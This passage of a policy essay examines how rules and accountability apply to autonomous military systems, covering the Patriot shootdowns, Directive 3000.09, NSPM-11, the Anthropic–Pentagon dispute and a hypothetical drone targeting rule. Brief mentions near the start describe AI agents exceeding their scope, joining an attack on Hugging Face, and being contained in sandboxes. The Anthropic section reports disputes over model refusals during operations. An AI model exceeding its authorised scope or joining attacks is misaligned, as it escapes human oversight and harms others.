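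Responsibility can also fall on an outside firm. According to ITPro, misconfigurations by a testing firm called Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A contractor can therefore help determine what an agent is able to do without appearing in any published account of who may approve what.

OpenAI removed some safeguards to learn how well its models could hack. These tests have no close military equivalent, since an air force testing a pilot's skill on a practice range does not normally suspend his rules of engagement. The results show what can happen when a company is wrong about the barriers it relies on. Because some safeguards had been removed, the results do not show how often an agent would exceed its scope while working for a customer with the usual safeguards in place.

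Punishment also works differently for agents. Lavelle could lose his command, and the next general could learn from it. An agent has no career to protect, so the threat of an inquiry has to influence the people and company that run it. Training can change an agent's behaviour more directly and improve every copy of a model at once, but it can also spread a mistake to every copy. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within a few days.

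As of 18 November, OpenAI still based its approach to research on containing models in sandboxes, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under its published rules, staff can pause a suspicious run, but no public official has to approve the restart.

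## How might disclosure change the rules for autonomous weapons and military AI?

Weapons that can choose a target and fire without a further human decision are much older than OpenAI's agents. The best-documented failures involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

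### The Patriot in Iraq

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery cannot fire until a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where its users could tolerate a high risk of error. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

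Hawley is an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time to manage an engagement by hand. Stories of near misses with friendly aircraft followed, but no aircraft was lost, and the Army became more confident in automatic mode.

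In the first shooting of 2003, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Patriot units could fire at such missiles in self-defence, so they had authority to shoot if the classification was right. Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave officers time to check again.

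The F-18 was shot down under this tighter rule. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the officer directing the battalion told his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the fighter. The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure, so the shot was unintended rather than clearly unauthorised.

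#### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, identified three main shortfalls. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

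That protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. For example, if the batteries made two million observations and the software misclassified one in a million, two friendly aircraft would look like enemy missiles.

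The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. But it judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, so switching off the automatic mode would have weakened that defence.

#### Tighter, but hardly better defined

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The new rule did not help anyone tell a fighter from a missile. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the change. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

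The Army's later changes addressed more of the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes new software and a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the sky. But in an operational test that ended in 2006, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems that the test had revealed.

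By 2017 instructors were teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but courses were not much longer. Autonomous and near-autonomous systems also had to remain under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody had ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials could claim to meet this requirement by putting "a warm body" at the controls.

### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

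The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

This phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides when and where to release a weapon, and against what type of target, may have exercised enough judgement. The directive is more specific in requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator. It also requires the department to test weapons realistically and retest them after software changes.

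The directive also requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and it requires a second senior review before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for manual control. A new system resembling Patriot might therefore avoid senior review, depending on what it protected.

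The 2023 revision made this approval process easier to follow but not much stricter. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

#### What it leaves open

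The directive does not say how much judgement is appropriate in a given case. An officer might study one target for an hour or approve 60 in a morning, and a lawyer could defend either. It is also not always clear which weapons count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the directive needs tighter definitions.

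The rule on autonomous weapons does not cover software that helps people choose targets. Maven helped planners prepare the target list that included the Minab school, but people approved the target, so Maven was not acting as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would bring targeting software within the rule but give reviewers far more to examine.

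Officials have sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But an operator need not be in the loop once someone has activated an autonomous weapon. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, which is a much weaker promise.

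Outsiders cannot easily check how the department applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. If a newspaper revealed a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon, readers might not learn whether officials had reviewed the weapon, exempted it or waived the review.

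### A rewrite in 90 days

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive had become public by 2 December.

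Senator Gallego questioned the speed of the rewrite and asked Hegseth how the department would protect Americans and allies from unintended harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). His concern was reasonable, since the Army was still finding familiar faults in Patriot three years after the shootings. But a short deadline could help if officials used it to settle a few known ambiguities.

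Congress could also use the defence acts to influence the rules. It could withhold money to obtain test results or attack logs for an autonomous weapon, as it did in the act for fiscal year 2026 to obtain records of the boat strikes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed for 2027 a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Section 917 of the committee's bill would give the command its own budget and authority over operational testing. The House had no matching provision. Making one command responsible for both adopting weapons quickly and testing them would be risky because the command would have a reason to play down bad results.

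Hegseth is already preparing a similar command and wants it operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a memo of 30 November stating that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. She reports deadlines covering careers, buying equipment and choosing a commander, but none for new rules on using the weapons.

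### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies, as well as officials and commanders, try to set limits on military AI. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to restrict some uses of its Claude models. Their dispute was over autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from defence contracts.

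The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a model that might refuse to work during an operation, when a refusal could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

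Anthropic denied that it was a supply-chain risk. It argued that the law required malice and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the company later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment.

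The two courts reached different results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation. She called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2–1, under a broader law. The majority held that the Pentagon's fear of refusal was reasonable and that the law did not require malice. The dissenting judge thought it did.

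The appeals court also found that the designation it upheld was a response to Anthropic refusing a contract term, not to its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In mid-November the designation was still in force, and Anthropic was challenging the ruling.

The Pentagon has a good argument about civilian control, because voters can replace a president but not a software company's managers. A model that unexpectedly refuses an instruction in combat could also endanger troops. Anthropic has a good argument about reliability, because a supplier may know what its product does badly. Clearer warnings about the software's errors would have helped Patriot's operators. A supplier can also refuse to sell for a use it considers unsafe, and the buyer can then go elsewhere.

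Both arguments favour settling the limits before anyone deploys the system. NSPM-11 deals with part of the problem by requiring contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* notes that the ban also covers material changes to a system. These terms give the government more control over suppliers but don't define what a weapon running their software may attack.

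### How is a machine different from a commander?

After a disclosure, a government can punish a commander, retrain him or change his orders. Some of these remedies do nothing to a machine.

| | Commander | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | May make him hold back | Affects only the people who build, buy or use it |
| Correcting an error | Officers must learn the new rule | One update can change every copy |
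| Evidence | Memory, messages and written reports | Logs, if the designers chose to record the right things |
| Possible fault | The commander, his superiors or his subordinates | The operator, commander, supplier or buyer |

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order led to the F-18 shooting, saying he should have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand might have made other officers more careful, but it could not have changed how a launcher in automatic mode responded when made ready.

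As with AI agents, an update can also spread an error. If a supplier accidentally trains a drone to identify an airport radar as a missile radar, every drone with the update could make the same mistake that day. Human commanders tend to make different mistakes from one another. Crews also have to understand the update, which the Army found difficult with Patriot.

Logs could give investigators better evidence than the false reports in the Lavelle case. But they contain only what designers decided to record, and the Defense Science Board often lacked enough data to establish exactly why Patriot had failed. A log of radar signals would also not record a general's private hint to use the weapon more aggressively.

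Pentagon guidance in effect since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records could help investigators trace a fault to a particular version, but they do not show why a weapon fired.

Automation may also remove the people who disclose wrongdoing. Sergeant Franks and Major Knight learned from routine paperwork about the bombing they later reported to senators. If a drone chooses its target and writes its own report, perhaps nobody in a job like theirs will see the problem. The drone's log might be more accurate than Franks's form, but disclosure would still require someone outside the unit to read it and be free to tell a legislator.

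Assigning fault is harder too. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. Ding (2024) studied four cases of military software, including the Patriot shootings, and found that choices by contractors and senior procurement officials were central to the accident risks in each. An inquiry limited to the unit that fired would therefore miss some of the people best able to prevent the next accident. Operators can still be at fault, for example if they ignore a clear warning.

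### A hypothetical drone rule

The following example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. An air force sends drones to protect its aircraft from missile batteries. Its first rule borrows the phrase from the Lavelle case:

- **Original:** a drone may attack only radars "activated against" friendly forces.

A drone then destroys a radar that was searching the sky but not guiding a missile. A newspaper reveals the attack, and officials consider two replacements:

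- **Tighter:** a drone may attack only radars "activated against" friendly forces, and a human officer must approve each attack.
- **Better defined:** a drone may attack a radar after receiving its missile-guidance signal for three seconds without a break. The drone must attack within 60 seconds of last receiving the signal. It may operate for two hours inside a marked area that excludes towns. Its unit must send headquarters the recorded signal, time, location and images within an hour of any attack.

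Under the tighter version, the officer must still decide what "activated against" means. The better-defined version would have prevented the attack the newspaper reported, because the search radar never sent a guidance signal.

Suppose the enemy normally switches on its guidance radar 20 seconds before launching a missile, and the drone's weapon takes ten seconds to arrive. Under the tighter version, an officer takes six seconds to approve the attack, so the drone hits the radar after 16 seconds. Under the better-defined version, the drone spends three seconds confirming the signal and hits the radar after 13 seconds, so both versions would normally stop the launch in time.

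#### The enemy links its radars

The enemy now links its search radars to its missile batteries, as North Vietnam did, so the guidance radar can stay off until four seconds before launch.

| Rule | Time from signal to hit | Before linking | After linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter | 6 + 10 = 16 seconds | 4 seconds before launch | 12 seconds after launch |
| Better defined | 3 + 10 = 13 seconds | 7 seconds before launch | 9 seconds after launch |

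Under the tighter version, the officer may try to solve the problem by approving attacks on search radars, which are always on, so almost any of them could become a target. The officer on the next shift may read the same words narrowly and refuse every request. If requests arrive every few seconds, either officer might start approving them without much thought, which would reduce human judgement to Hawley's warm body. But a person might at least notice the new tactic and ask for a ruling.

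Under the better-defined version, every drone waits for the named signal and so always attacks too late to prevent the launch. The logs show no violations, so headquarters might keep losing aircraft while believing the rule works. An engineer could then add search-radar signals to the software's target list. This would apply the broadest reading of "activated against" to every drone at once, possibly without anyone changing the written rule.

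#### A trigger for review

A precise rule needs a set trigger for review because the software will keep applying it after the facts behind it have changed. The trigger should depend on what happens to friendly aircraft as well as on what the drones record. In this example, the air force could add:

- The commander must request a review within 24 hours if an enemy launches a missile at a friendly aircraft less than 13 seconds after the guidance signal appears, or without any signal.
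- Nobody may change the types of signal a drone can attack without the defense secretary's approval.
- The secretary must confirm, amend or suspend the rule within 72 hours of a request.
- The rule expires after 30 days unless the secretary renews it.

The drone needs 13 seconds to confirm the signal and hit the radar, so a single launch with less warning than that shows that the rule no longer works. An annual review like the one in NSPM-11 could come many months too late, and a requirement to test new software would not help if the enemy's tactics had changed but the software had not.

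In 1972, a compulsory review would have required Washington to answer General Abrams's warning about linked radars. Civilian officials could still have accepted the risk to aircraft rather than allow more attacks.

An enemy might exploit the trigger by launching a single missile to get the drones grounded, so the review should not automatically suspend the rule. The commander could keep aircraft out of range while the secretary decides, although this would be difficult if troops on the ground needed their support.

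The secretary might decide to let drones attack search radars close to known missile batteries. Some of those radars might also guide civilian airliners, so the new text would have to specify how drones should identify the ones that do, or require a person to check each target.
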